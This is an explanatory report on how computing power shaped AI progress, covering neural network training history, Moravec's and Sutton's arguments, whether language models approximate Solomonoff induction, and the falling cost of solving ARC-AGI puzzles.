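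Simulating a brain also takes far more computation when we don't know which details matter. At 26 billion FLOPs per second for each neuron, a human brain would need about 2 × 10^21 FLOPs per second, two million times Cotra's central estimate of 10^15 for the brain's own computation. If her estimate is right, 32 years of human learning takes about 10^24 FLOPs, 1/500 of what was used to train Grok 4. Existing computers could then run a learning program as efficient as the brain, but nobody knows how to write one.

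Cotra thought it unlikely that engineers would match that efficiency soon. Evolution may have equipped babies with useful expectations about faces, objects and language. The neural networks of 2020 also needed much more experience than people do. She estimated that GPT-3, a language model from that year, had trained on as much text as a person could read in about 100 lifetimes.

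## How did neural networks go from too slow to useful?

Neural networks are the best historical example of a general learning method that became useful only once computers got faster. By 1989 researchers had most of the ideas behind today's networks, but their computers were fast enough to train only very small ones. Large networks became practical around 2012, after researchers started training them on chips designed for video games.

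The first neural networks were physical machines rather than programs. *Deep Learning Hardware* (LeCun, 2019) notes that the perceptron, a learning machine of the late 1950s, stored its weights in motorised dials, and that a similar machine called Adaline used electrochemical cells. A larger network therefore needed more parts. On a digital computer, weights are numbers in memory, so the size of a network depends mostly on how quickly the computer can adjust them.

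### Training by gradients

Each unit in a network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the total and passes it on to the next layer. Training usually starts with random weights. For each example, the computer compares the network's output with the right answer, calculates the error E, and changes every weight w a little:

new w = w − η · ∂E/∂w

Here ∂E/∂w, the gradient, is the rate at which the error rises as w increases, and η is a small number that sets the step size. Suppose a network has one weight, w = 1, and should turn an input of 2 into an output of 6. It outputs 2, so the squared error is 16. The gradient is −16, and with η = 0.05 the weight rises to 1.8. The output is now 3.6 and the squared error falls to 5.76.

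A computer could estimate the gradient for each weight by changing that weight slightly and running the network again, but a network with a million weights would then need a million runs per example. Backpropagation, which several researchers invented independently from the 1960s onwards, calculates all the gradients in a single pass backwards through the network. This takes about twice as much work as running the network forwards. Since the forward run needs one multiplication and one addition per weight, the total for a simple network is about

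6 × number of weights × number of training examples

where an example counts again each time the network sees it. Doubling the number of weights doubles the work, and so does doubling the data. A computer that is a thousand times faster can therefore train a network about 32 times larger on 32 times as much data in the same time.

The amount of computation doesn't grow exponentially with the number of weights, because the computer uses each wrong answer to work out which way to change every weight instead of trying every possible setting. The digit reader that Yann LeCun and his colleagues trained in 1989 had 9,760 weights. Even if each weight could take only two values, there would be about 10^2938 possible settings, but training took 167,693 steps.

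Gradient training lacks the guarantees of the universal learners. It can end with a poor set of weights, and it can't find a solution that the network's structure doesn't allow. Researchers learned only by experience that large networks usually end up with good weights.

Measured training times roughly fit the formula. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) trained a network with 1.34 million weights in 23 hours and one with 12.11 million in 115 hours. The larger network had nine times as many weights but took only five times as long to train, probably because larger networks make better use of the chip.

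### From zip codes to ImageNet

LeCun's network learned to read handwritten digits from US zip codes. It trained on 7,291 small images, going through them 23 times in three days on a Sun workstation. It then got 5% of the test digits wrong. The network used the same weights at many positions in the image, so each image needed about 64,000 multiplications. Training took about 6 × 10^10 FLOPs, so the workstation performed only about 250,000 FLOPs a second.

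Ordinary processors are poorly suited to neural networks because they carry out instructions largely one after another, while most of a network's multiplications are independent and could happen at the same time. Graphics processors (GPUs) are much better suited because they calculate the colours of many pixels at once. But until 2007, programmers had to express any other calculation as drawing operations. That year Nvidia released CUDA, a general programming language for its GPUs.

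The first large gains came in 2009. In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng ran one step in training deep belief networks, which learn from unlabelled data, 12 to 72 times faster on a GPU than on a dual-core processor. Training a network with 100 million weights now took about a day instead of several weeks. The earlier deep belief networks they list had at most 3.8 million weights. Moving data in and out of the GPU's memory took up 99.5% of the 20 milliseconds needed to multiply two 1,000-by-1,000 tables of numbers, so they reorganised the calculation to keep all the weights on the GPU throughout training.

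Cireşan, Schmidhuber and colleagues then tried plain backpropagation on large networks. Their GPU ran it 40 times faster than an ordinary processor, so their longest run took nearly five days instead of about half a year. The network misread 35 of 10,000 digits in a standard test, while the best earlier methods, which were more complicated, misread 39. The group concluded that progress in hardware may matter more than in algorithms. In *Flexible, High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2011), the same group trained networks similar to LeCun's up to 60 times faster than on an ordinary processor, cutting one pass through the training data from 35 hours to 35 minutes.

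AlexNet brought these methods to ordinary photographs in 2012. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes the network, which has 60 million weights and sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained it on 1.2 million labelled photographs from ImageNet, a database with a yearly contest. They report that on the images from the 2010 contest, the right category was missing from the network's top five guesses 17.0% of the time. In the 2012 contest, a version of the network had an error rate of 15.3% by the same measure, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

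Training AlexNet took five to six days on two GPUs that sold for $500 each. It required about 5 × 10^17 FLOPs, seven million times as many as LeCun's network, but took only about twice as long. The 1989 workstation would have needed nearly 60,000 years to train AlexNet. Between 1989 and 2012, the speed at which researchers could train a leading network almost doubled every year. That is much faster than computing per dollar, which has grown 1.5 times a year over the long run, partly because researchers had switched to more suitable chips and written better code for them.

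Ordinary processors could also train large networks, but it took a huge number of them. In 2012, Ranzato, Monga and colleagues trained a network with a billion connections for three days on 16,000 processor cores (*Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*). A year later, *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* described how to train networks of that size on a few machines with GPUs.

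### Karpathy's rerun

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt LeCun's digit reader and tested how much 33 years of progress could improve it. The original images seem to be lost, so he made similar ones from a newer collection, and had to guess some details of the original method. His blog post about the work later became a teaching exercise, Chameleon's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"* (2023).

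Training took about 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop, roughly 1/3,000 of the time it took in 1989. The error rate was 4.1%, close to the original 5%, and the difference may come from the substitute images. Faster hardware shortened training but didn't make the network much more accurate. Training for more passes with the original method didn't help much either.

He then kept the size of the network fixed and added newer methods one after another:

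| Version | Passes through the data | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Original method | 23 | 4.1% |
| Modern way of measuring the error | 23 | 4.4% |
| Also a newer rule for adjusting the weights | 23 | 3.6% |
| Also images shifted by up to one pixel | 60 | 2.2% |
| Also dropout and a simpler function in each unit | 80 | 1.6% |
| Original method, seven times as many images | 100 | 2.7% |
| All the newer methods, seven times as many images | 100 | 1.3% |

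The newer methods cut the error by about 60%. They also made training almost four times as long, so it would have taken nearly 12 days on the 1989 workstation. LeCun's group could have waited that long, so this network was held back by a lack of ideas and labelled images. But at 90 seconds a run, a researcher can test 960 variations in a day, while at three days a run, a researcher with one workstation can test only about 120 in a year. Faster computers probably helped people find the better methods, even when those methods could have run on slower ones.

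After these changes, Karpathy ran out of easy improvements. He thought further progress would require a larger network, and that someone sent back to 1989 would eventually get stuck without a bigger computer. He deliberately kept the network's size fixed, so his experiment doesn't show how much a larger one would have helped.

The rerun also shows that a faster chip helps only if the program can use it. Karpathy tried an A100, a data-centre GPU, and training was slower than on his laptop. The network is tiny and adjusts its weights after every image, which leaves most of the chip idle. He estimated that processing all the images together could make training another 100 times faster, but that would change the training method.

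### Changes in method that larger networks needed

Several changes made it possible to turn extra speed into better results:

- Convolution applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, so the network doesn't have to learn separately what a shape looks like in each place. LeCun's network already used it. The plain network that Cireşan and colleagues trained in 2010 did without, but it had about 1,200 times as many weights and read only digits that were already centred.
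- Simpler functions in the units keep the gradients from vanishing. If each layer shrinks the gradient to a quarter, ten layers shrink it to about a millionth, and the early layers hardly learn. AlexNet used a function that passes on positive numbers unchanged. Cireşan and colleagues trained nine hidden layers with an older function, so extra speed could partly make up for the problem.
- Altered copies of the training images provide more data. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the 2011 network's error fell from 28.9% to 20.3% when Cireşan and colleagues shifted the images by up to 5%. This made each pass 19% longer. Using four times as many feature detectors per layer made each pass eight times longer and reduced the error only to 19.5%.
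- Dropout switches off random units during training, so that no unit can depend too much on particular others. AlexNet had about 50 weights for every training image, enough to memorise much of the data, and Krizhevsky and colleagues found dropout very effective at preventing this.
- Residual connections, which researchers introduced in 2015, let information skip past layers. They made networks with more than a hundred layers trainable. In a network as small as LeCun's they would make little difference.

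Large labelled datasets mattered as well, since AlexNet's 1.2 million photographs were about 160 times as many images as LeCun's group had.

### Moravec's forecast

Moravec (1998) argued in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that AI improves about as fast as its researchers get faster hardware. Computers became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI programs still ran at about one million instructions per second (1 MIPS) because research groups used the gains to buy cheaper machines for more people. After 1990, the power available to each program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. Programs that could read text, recognise speech and steer vehicles followed.

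Chess is his best evidence because the freeze didn't affect it. Computer companies lent chess programmers their fastest machines for publicity, and between 1958 and 1997 chess programs went from playing terribly to beating the world champion. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since chess has fixed rules and a clear goal, so faster machines help more directly there than in a field like translation. But it suggests that the rest of AI might have advanced sooner on better hardware.

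Moravec also expected learning to replace hand-written rules as computers got faster. At 10 MIPS, the best programs for reading printed text used hand-designed shape detectors. At 100 MIPS, programs that learned from examples did better, because learning could set more adjustable numbers than a programmer could set by hand.

Hans Moravec estimated what a machine would need to match a person by starting from the retina. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second, and a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10^9 instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it would take 10^14 instructions a second, or 100 million MIPS. He allowed one byte of memory for each of 100 trillion connections, or 100 terabytes. He predicted that machines with this power would cost $1,000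 sometime in the 2020s.

He was about right for the arithmetic that neural networks use. At the H100's 2023 price, $1,000 bought about 3 × 10^13 operations a second. If that grew by a factor of 1.5 each year, $1,000 would buy 10^14 operations a second by 2026, although only as a share of a much more expensive chip. Going from 500 MIPS in 1998 to 100 million MIPS in 2028 requires the same growth rate. Cotra's central estimate for the brain, 10^15 operations a second, would move the date to the early 2030s.

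Moravec's forecast looks worse by his own measure, general-purpose instructions. A 16-core processor that completes 20 billion instructions per core each second is still about 300 times too slow. Memory has fallen even further behind. Moravec expected computers to have about one megabyte for every MIPS, which would give an H100 around 1,000 terabytes, but it has 80 gigabytes.

He also thought that nobody would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when millions of people were available. Yet he had noticed that a trained program can be copied, so one expensive training run can pay for itself across millions of users, which is why companies now spend far more than that. He expected the training computers to be perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the machines that used the results. Data centres such as Colossus 2 now far exceed that.

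### Sutton's bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), took a similar view of history in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers tend to build their own knowledge of a problem into their programs because this helps during the few years a project lasts. Over longer periods, computing becomes so much cheaper that simpler methods, which improve with more of it, overtake the hand-built ones.

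Sutton gives four examples. In chess, deep search on special hardware beat programs built around human understanding of the game. Programs succeeded at Go about 20 years later by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that encoded facts about words and the vocal tract, and neural networks later replaced those methods. In vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and other features. Sutton concludes that people should build programs that can discover things for themselves, rather than build the discoveries in.

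The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019), objecting that the successful systems had also needed a great deal of human ingenuity. For example, people had built convolution into vision networks so the networks didn't have to learn that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. Sutton mentions convolution but doesn't count it against his lesson. The two views are compatible if some built-in knowledge makes a method better at using computing. Convolution did this by reducing the number of weights, whereas a hand-written list of shapes limits what the program can ever recognise.

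### Hooker's hardware lottery

Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that an idea often wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whereas Sutton's account can suggest that the best general method wins in the end. On her account, neural networks were held back for decades because the available tools suited other methods. The popular AI languages of the time, LISP and Prolog, suited programs made of logical rules, and so did most of the specialised computers of the 1980s. A few companies and laboratories built chips for neural networks, but these had no consumer market to pay for further development. The video game market eventually paid for the development of GPUs, which happened to suit neural networks too.

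Hooker worries that today's specialised chips make other ideas harder to test. One example is capsule networks, which are designed to track how the parts of an object fit together. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but badly on chips built to multiply large tables of numbers. A new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two or three years to develop, so few companies will build one for an unproven idea. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about language models, since hardware that suits transformers may discourage work on alternatives such as text diffusion. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023), however, argues that researchers can also influence hardware, by writing algorithms for expected chips before they are widely available.

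Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on other hardware. The evidence for Sutton's principles is hard to interpret for the same reason. The encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson* cites a study of 20 years of computer vision papers, which found that the field had closely followed those principles. That could mean that the methods he favors work best, or that researchers chose methods to suit the GPUs they had.

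Program search may also have lost the hardware lottery. Nobody has built a mass-market chip for Levin search, and one might run it much faster than a GPU does. But a 40-fold speedup, like the one Cireşan and colleagues got, would let it find programs only about five bits longer in the same time.

### Why naive search didn't benefit

Sutton names search as one of the two methods that keep improving with more computing. An obvious objection is that naive search, which tries possibilities one after another, fails outside toy problems however much computing it gets. The universal learners are more general than anything on Sutton's list and can use unlimited computing, but they have nothing comparable to those methods' successes.

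The searches in his examples weren't naive. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million chess positions a second and looked about 14 half-moves ahead. It then gave positions a rough score, as Shannon had proposed, using a formula its makers had tuned with the help of grandmasters. According to Moravec, chess machines had become able to explore ten million times as many sequences of moves over 40 years. A good chess program does about six times as much work for each extra half-move, so this gain was worth roughly nine half-moves, which were enough only because of the rough score.

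A Go player has around 250 legal moves per turn, compared with about 35 in chess, and nobody managed to write a good enough formula for scoring positions. Faster search alone didn't solve the problem. Programs beat the best players after neural networks learned to score positions and suggest promising moves, which let the search ignore nearly all the others.

Neural networks also had an advantage over an exhaustive search for programs because even small networks were useful. A network that reads 95% of digits correctly can help sort mail, and a somewhat larger one makes fewer mistakes. Each improvement in hardware therefore gave researchers and companies a reason to continue. If a task needs a 200-bit program and a faster computer extends the program search from 60 bits to 70, the search may still find nothing useful.

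## Are large trained models a practical form of the universal learner?

Large language models can learn some new tasks from examples in their input, without any change to their weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. For example, a model given a few sentences in an invented code, with translations, may work out the code and translate the next sentence. One explanation is that training on very varied data turns a network into an approximation of Solomonoff induction. If so, people already use an approximate version of the universal learner every day.

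### How training can replace the search

Suppose we train a network on millions of sequences of coin flips. Half come from a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and half from one that lands heads 10% of the time, but the sequences aren't labeled. If a sequence starts with heads, there is a 90% chance it came from the first coin. The chance of another head is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. After two heads, it is 89%. These are the predictions of a Bayesian mixture, which gives each coin a weight, updates the weights after every flip and uses them to average the coins' predictions.

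The network can learn to make the same predictions without anyone programming Bayes' rule into it. Training reduces its average log loss, which is lowest when its predictions match the frequencies in the data. Since 82% of the sequences that start with heads continue with heads, the best prediction after one head is an 82% chance of another. The weights stay fixed after training, but the predictions still adapt because the input includes the flips so far.

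The same reasoning works for any collection of sources. If each source ν supplies a share w of the training sequences, the ideal prediction is

ξ(next | past) = Σ w(ν | past) · ν(next | past)

where w(ν | past) is the source's share after updating on the data so far. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, express a network's average loss as the loss of this mixture plus an excess, η, which is zero only if the network matches the mixture exactly.

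Calculating the mixture directly would require running every source for every prediction. A trained network needs only about two FLOPs per weight for each prediction, however many sources its training data came from. For a network with 100 billion weights, that is 2 × 10^11 FLOPs, which a current data-centre chip could do in a fifth of a millisecond at peak speed. Doing most of the computation once, in training, so that each later answer takes little computation is called amortised inference.

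To approximate Solomonoff induction in this way, a model should be trained on the output of random programs. Nobody can calculate Solomonoff's prior, but it is easy to sample from it by feeding coin flips to a general-purpose computer and recording what it prints. In practice, researchers have to limit the programs' length, running time and output. As these limits and the number of samples grow, the frequencies in the data approach the prior.

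Even with sampling, the work grows exponentially with program length. A particular program of l bits comes up about once in 2^l samples, so each extra bit doubles the data needed to include it. A network can do better only if it generalises from the programs in its training data to others, perhaps because they use similar loops.

### Networks trained on random programs

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024). They generated random programs in a tiny language with seven instructions, which move along a memory tape, change the number stored there, jump to another part of the program or print a symbol. Each program ran for up to 1,000 steps and printed up to 256 symbols. The group trained five kinds of network, including LSTMs and transformers, in three sizes. The transformers had two to six layers, and the largest had about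 five million weights if its layers had the usual proportions. Training it would have taken around 5 × 10^17 FLOPs, about as many as training AlexNet.

Each network trained on at most 64 million sequences. If coin flips had chosen the programs, that would be enough for any particular 26-bit program to come up about once. The researchers proved that they could make some programs more likely without losing universality, as long as every program kept some chance of appearing. Favoring some programs in this way produced 137 times as many interesting ones. Hardware improving by a factor of 1.5 a year would take about 12 years to match that gain.

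They also trained networks on two other kinds of data. One came from random context trees, the models that the scaled-down AIXI agent uses. They could calculate the exact Bayesian mixture for this data, and the largest transformer and LSTM matched it. This is the best evidence that ordinary training can find such a mixture, at least for a simple class of sources. The other came from 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, which each network had to learn all at once. The largest transformer did best on these tasks by a clear margin.

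Nobody can calculate the ideal predictions for sequences from random programs, so the group used an upper bound on the loss of Solomonoff's predictor. Its total loss on a sequence is at most the length of any program that prints the sequence. For each sequence, the group used the length of the program that had produced it, after removing unnecessary instructions. All the networks had a lower loss than this, although they had no access to the program. But the bound is loose, since many other programs may print the same sequence. As expected, the networks' losses were higher when the program was longer.

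Larger networks did better on all three kinds of data. It is less clear how much of what they learned transfers to other data. Transformers trained only on random programs became slightly more accurate on the algorithmic tasks, and LSTMs transferred best to the context trees. The baseline was random guessing, which is easy to beat.

The networks also had trouble when tested on sequences of 1,024 symbols instead of 256. The transformers failed, while the LSTMs did best. A good approximation of Solomonoff induction should make fewer errors per symbol as it receives more data, because its total error on a computable source is limited. Grau-Moya and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee their networks are universal.

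Random programs may not be the best source of training data. Achille and Soatto argue that a universal solver would learn nothing from data sampled from Solomonoff's prior, because the data contain no information about the next task that the solver doesn't already have. A new network does benefit at first, because it has to learn how the programming language behaves. But a random program is extremely unlikely to play chess or write a story. Grau-Moya and colleagues think language models have an advantage here, because their training data come from people and therefore resemble the tasks people want done. They suggest adding data from random programs to existing datasets.

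### Small average errors and large errors on rare sources

No real network has an excess loss of exactly zero. Li and Teng studied how much a small excess matters. Averaged over all sources in their training proportions, it adds an error of at most order η. For a single source with a share w of the training data, the total squared error can be much larger, of order

log(1/w) + η/w

In a universal mixture, a source with a K-bit description has a share of about 2^−K, so the second term becomes η·2^K. If η is 0.01 bits, this term is about 10 bits when K is 10 and 11 million bits when K is 30.

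Li and Teng proved that errors can be this large by constructing a predictor whose failures few tests would reveal. For example, an opening might have a one-in-a-million chance of appearing under the mixture. If the predictor is changed to give each of the 10,000 bits after this opening a 50% chance of being a 1, its average loss rises by at most 0.01 bits, because the opening is so rare. But on a source that always starts with this opening and continues with a fixed sequence, the predictor does no better than chance on those 10,000 bits.

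The construction is a worst case, and it doesn't show that gradient training produces errors like this. But a network with limited capacity can usually reduce its average loss most by improving on common sources, so it could plausibly do badly on rare ones.

Faster hardware improves the worst case only slowly. To keep the same bound for sources that are one bit more complex, a developer has to halve η. If each halving took ten times as much computing, for example, covering ten more bits would take ten billion times as much, or 57 years of hardware progress.

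Changing the data is a better remedy. Raising a task's share from one in a million to one in a thousand reduces the η/w term a thousandfold and hardly changes the shares of the other tasks. Li and Teng see this as a reason to create synthetic data for important tasks that are rare in the original data. But someone has to identify those tasks, which an ideal universal learner would not require.

### Do language models approximate Solomonoff induction?

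The work on random programs chose its data so that the ideal predictor would be Solomonoff's. Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, make a stronger claim about ordinary language models. Their argument goes as follows:

1. A language model can compress text. If it gives a text x the probability P, a method called arithmetic coding can store x in about −log₂ P bits.
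2. The compressed text, the model, the number of decoding steps and a random seed together form a program that prints x and then continues it.
3. Adding up 2^−length over all the seeds gives a number that is at most M(x), Solomonoff's prior, because M(x) also counts every other program that prints x.
4. Training reduces the model's loss, which shortens the compressed text and raises this number towards M(x).

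The second step seems to require an enormous program. A model with 100 billion weights of 16 bits each is 1.6 trillion bits long, so its probability under Solomonoff's prior would be negligible. Wan and Mei avoid this problem by building the trained weights into the reference machine. This is mathematically legitimate, but a short program is then just one that this model compresses well.

Sterkenburg's objection that any computable method counts as an approximation therefore applies here too. A predictor that always gives 0 and 1 equal chances also yields a sum below M(x), and so does one that has memorised a single book. The fourth step doesn't rule this out, because a number can rise towards M(x) without ever getting close. Wan and Mei's formula for the next symbol returns the model's own probability after rescaling, so it matches Solomonoff's prediction only if the sum was already a good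 approximation. According to *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026), a later version of the argument states this as an assumption.

Wan and Mei also used their theory to choose examples for a model's input. They compared examples where the model had given the right answer a low probability with examples where it had given it a high one. The first kind led to higher accuracy in all 12 combinations of model and task (recognising spam, emotions or news topics), by between 0.1 and 13.5 percentage points. This is only weak evidence for a connection with Solomonoff, because many theories of learning would predict that a model learns more from difficult examples.

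Zenil and colleagues object that log loss contains no preference for short programs. Minimising it makes a model reproduce the distribution of its training data. Grau-Moya's networks got their preference for short programs from their data, whereas a language model is trained on a mixture of whatever people have written. More computing brings the model closer to that mixture but doesn't turn the mixture into Solomonoff's. Zenil and colleagues accept that a network could still learn a procedure resembling Solomonoff induction, but say the training objective alone doesn't imply that it will.

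Defenders can answer that training may favour simple programs in other ways. Grau-Moya and colleagues cite evidence that networks with random initial weights tend to compute simple functions. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves a related result for training with a penalty on large weights. As tasks become more complex, the best possible network compresses the data about as well as the best combination of a short program and a close fit. But gradient training may not find that network.

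Zenil and colleagues also tested 26 versions of language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, on sequences of digits generated by 177,591 programs. They compared the models with a simple rule that counts how often each digit has appeared. If a mixture gives this rule a weight of one tenth, its total loss can exceed the rule's by at most log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, however long the sequence is. After 24 digits, the best model's total loss exceeded the rule's by 4.5 bits and the median model's by 36.5 bits, or about 1.5 bits per digit. Over 256 digits, the excess leveled off at 7 to 13 bits for the three best models but kept growing for others.

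The choice of one tenth is somewhat arbitrary. A mixture that gave the counting rule a weight between about 1/128 and 1/8,000 would show a gap of 7 to 13 bits, so the three best models could still be doing something similar. The models also gave some probability to symbols other than digits, which increased their loss, and they ran with their parameters compressed to between 1.9 and 8.5 bits each. Still, a general learner should soon learn to expect only digits and do nearly as well as a counting rule, and most of these models did not.

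A more modest version of the claim doesn't require Solomonoff's particular prior. The guarantee for mixtures holds for any positive weights, so a model trained on human data could be a good mixture over human sources without favouring short programs. Such a model would be less general than Solomonoff induction but more useful to people. Researchers can test this claim by measuring how close a network comes to the best possible predictor on data from known sources, as they did with context trees.

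### Agents that plan with a learned predictor

An approximation of AIXI also has to choose actions, which affects what it has to predict. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) extends Li and Teng's analysis to agents that use a learned predictor to plan. Training gives the predictor no information about the results of actions that never appear in the data. If it overestimates the reward from one of these actions, the planner will tend to choose that action.

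Suppose a lever was pulled in only one of every thousand training episodes, but the deployed agent always pulls it. Errors in predicting what happens next can then count a thousand times as much as in training. If the environment also made up only a thousandth of the training data, the two factors can multiply to a million, but only the first applies if nothing the agent has observed before the prediction distinguishes this environment from the others.

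Suwandi also bounds how far the predictor's estimate of an agent's total reward can be from the ideal mixture's estimate. With rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, the error is at most

δ + √(ln 2 · c · η / 2)

where δ is the chance that the agent enters a situation more than c times as common in deployment as in training. If c is 100, η is 0.001 bits and δ is 2%, the bound is about 0.21. Reducing the second term tenfold requires an excess loss a hundred times smaller, and no amount of improvement on the old data reduces δ. An agent can reduce it by collecting data about unfamiliar actions or by avoiding them.

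These results assume that the predictor has a small excess loss on the right kind of data, and Suwandi notes that a low loss on ordinary text doesn't establish this. Training on records of people's actions can also lead to wrong predictions. If a doctor prescribes a drug after noticing something that isn't in the written record, a model trained on the record may misjudge what the drug would do for other patients.

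### Moving AIXI's planning into the predictor

Prediction can also replace some of the planning. In 2023 Elliot Catt and colleagues at Google DeepMind described Self-AIXI, a version of AIXI that predicts its own future actions as well as its perceptions. AIXI works out the best action at every point of every possible future. Self-AIXI instead estimates how much reward would follow each possible next action if it then acted as it predicts it will, and picks the action with the highest estimate. As its choices improve, it learns to predict the improved behaviour. Catt and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, its behaviour converges to AIXI's.

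This removes the search for the best action at later steps, but the agent still needs to average over everything that might happen. A practical system could sample a few futures or train a network to estimate the total reward directly. With four possible actions, it would then compare only four estimates instead of the 10^18 futures in the earlier ten-step example. Self-AIXI remains uncomputable because it still predicts with a universal mixture.

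*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends self-prediction to agents that share a world. Each agent considers hypotheses about the whole universe, including itself, so its own actions can be evidence about what similar agents will do. For example, an agent playing against an exact copy of itself can expect that if it cooperates, the copy will too. To let each agent consider hypotheses that contain the others, the theory uses reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that can consult the same device. Meulemans and colleagues point out that current agents built on language models also predict actions and perceptions, which makes the theory a possible model of them. This similarity doesn't show that those agents have learned anything close to the ideal predictions.

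### Fixed computing per step

A transformer uses the same number of layers for every symbol, however hard the next one is to predict. Grau-Moya and colleagues' largest transformer had six layers, but some of the programs that generated its data ran for 1,000 steps, so it couldn't have reproduced them at one step per layer. Adding layers helps, but there will always be programs that run for more steps than the transformer has layers.

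A network can sometimes use a shortcut that needs fewer layers than the program has steps. Grau-Moya and colleagues cite a proof that transformers can represent simple machines with a fixed amount of memory using a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. For 1,000 steps, the base-2 logarithm is about 10. Not every program has a known shortcut of this kind.

The more general solution is chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model writes intermediate steps and reads them back as part of its input. Each step gives it another pass through all its layers. Writing 10,000 pieces of text with the 100-billion-weight model would take about 2 × 10^15 FLOPs, or two seconds at a chip's peak speed. Training therefore hasn't fully amortised inference, because the model has to repeat some of the computation for every difficult question.

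A model's memory is also limited because it can read only a certain amount of text at once. Suwandi shows that discarding older information can impose a minimum on η that no amount of training removes. Developers can give a model external memory or let it write and run programs. This makes the whole system more general than the network alone, but the system still has to find the right program.

Achille and Soatto treat a large trained model as a Levin search guided by a language model. They warn that very large systems could become "savants" that solve problems by brute force without having learned anything that helps with other problems. They therefore suggest judging a system by its success per unit of time or computation.

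### How to tell adaptation from recall

A high score on a familiar kind of test can come from recall, search or adaptation. Researchers can separate these by generating new tasks after training, from sources whose best possible predictions they can calculate. A model that adapts should make better predictions as it reads more examples, and its total excess loss should stay within a fixed number of bits. A model that only recalls will not improve much on a rule it has never encountered. Researchers can also replace familiar symbols with arbitrary ones. If a model can add ordinary numbers but can't learn to add when the digits have new names, even after many examples, it is probably relying on recall.

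The tests should include sequences longer than those in training and rules that are rare there, since Li and Teng showed that a model can score well on average and still fail on rare sources. Rules whose shortest known programs differ in length would be especially informative. A general learner should need more examples as the program gets longer, but its performance shouldn't drop sharply just because a rule doesn't resemble the training data.

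*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) provides a useful comparison with large trained models. It uses a neural network to approximate the best possible compression of ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The network starts without any training data, so it can't have memorised similar puzzles. If a large trained model solves many more of them, its advantage must come from what it learned in training, its larger size or the extra computing it uses. Testing the trained model on puzzles with unfamiliar rules would then show how much of its knowledge is general.

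Some recent results can't be simple recall, because nobody had written the proofs before. Genewein and colleagues list a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts by AI models, many of which a computer can check. But mathematics is well represented in the training data, checkable proofs allow much trial and error, and Genewein and colleagues say such work is possible today only at a steep cost. The results are therefore stronger evidence that these systems can solve new problems in mathematics than that they could learn an unfamiliar subject from a few examples.

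## Which adaptive systems are held back by speed or cost today?

The ARC-AGI puzzles provide an unusually good record of what it costs a computer to adapt to something new. The AI researcher François Chollet published the first collection, ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each puzzle has its own rule for turning one coloured grid into another. The solver infers the rule from a few example pairs, typically three, and applies it to a new grid. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reports that an average online worker solves 77% of the public evaluation puzzles. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, has required developers to report costs along with scores since the end of 2024.

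### From $4,560 to 52 cents

OpenAI's o3 preview was the first general language model to do well on these puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports two runs on 100 unpublished puzzles. With six attempts per puzzle, o3 solved 75.7% at $26 per puzzle. With 1,024 attempts, it solved 87.5% at $4,560 per puzzle and wrote about 57 million tokens (short pieces of text) for each one. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle. The larger run took 13.8 minutes per puzzle instead of 1.3, only 11 times as long for 171 times as many attempts, presumably because many ran in parallel.

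OpenAI did not publish how o3 worked. ARC Prize's best guess was that it searched through programs written in plain language. The model would write many chains of reasoning, each listing possible steps for solving the puzzle, and a second model would judge which were promising. GPT-4o, an earlier model without such a search, scored 5%, although simple brute-force search had reached up to 50% years before.

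Prices then fell quickly. The last column shows how long the same fall from $4,560 would take if it came from hardware improving by a factor of 1.5 a year.

| Solver | Score on ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per puzzle | Equivalent hardware progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, 1,024 attempts | 87.5% | $4,560 | – |
| o3 preview, 6 attempts | 75.7% | $26 | 13 years |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 | 15 years |
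| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 96% | $7.17 | 16 years |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | $1.88 | 19 years |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | $0.52 | 22 years |

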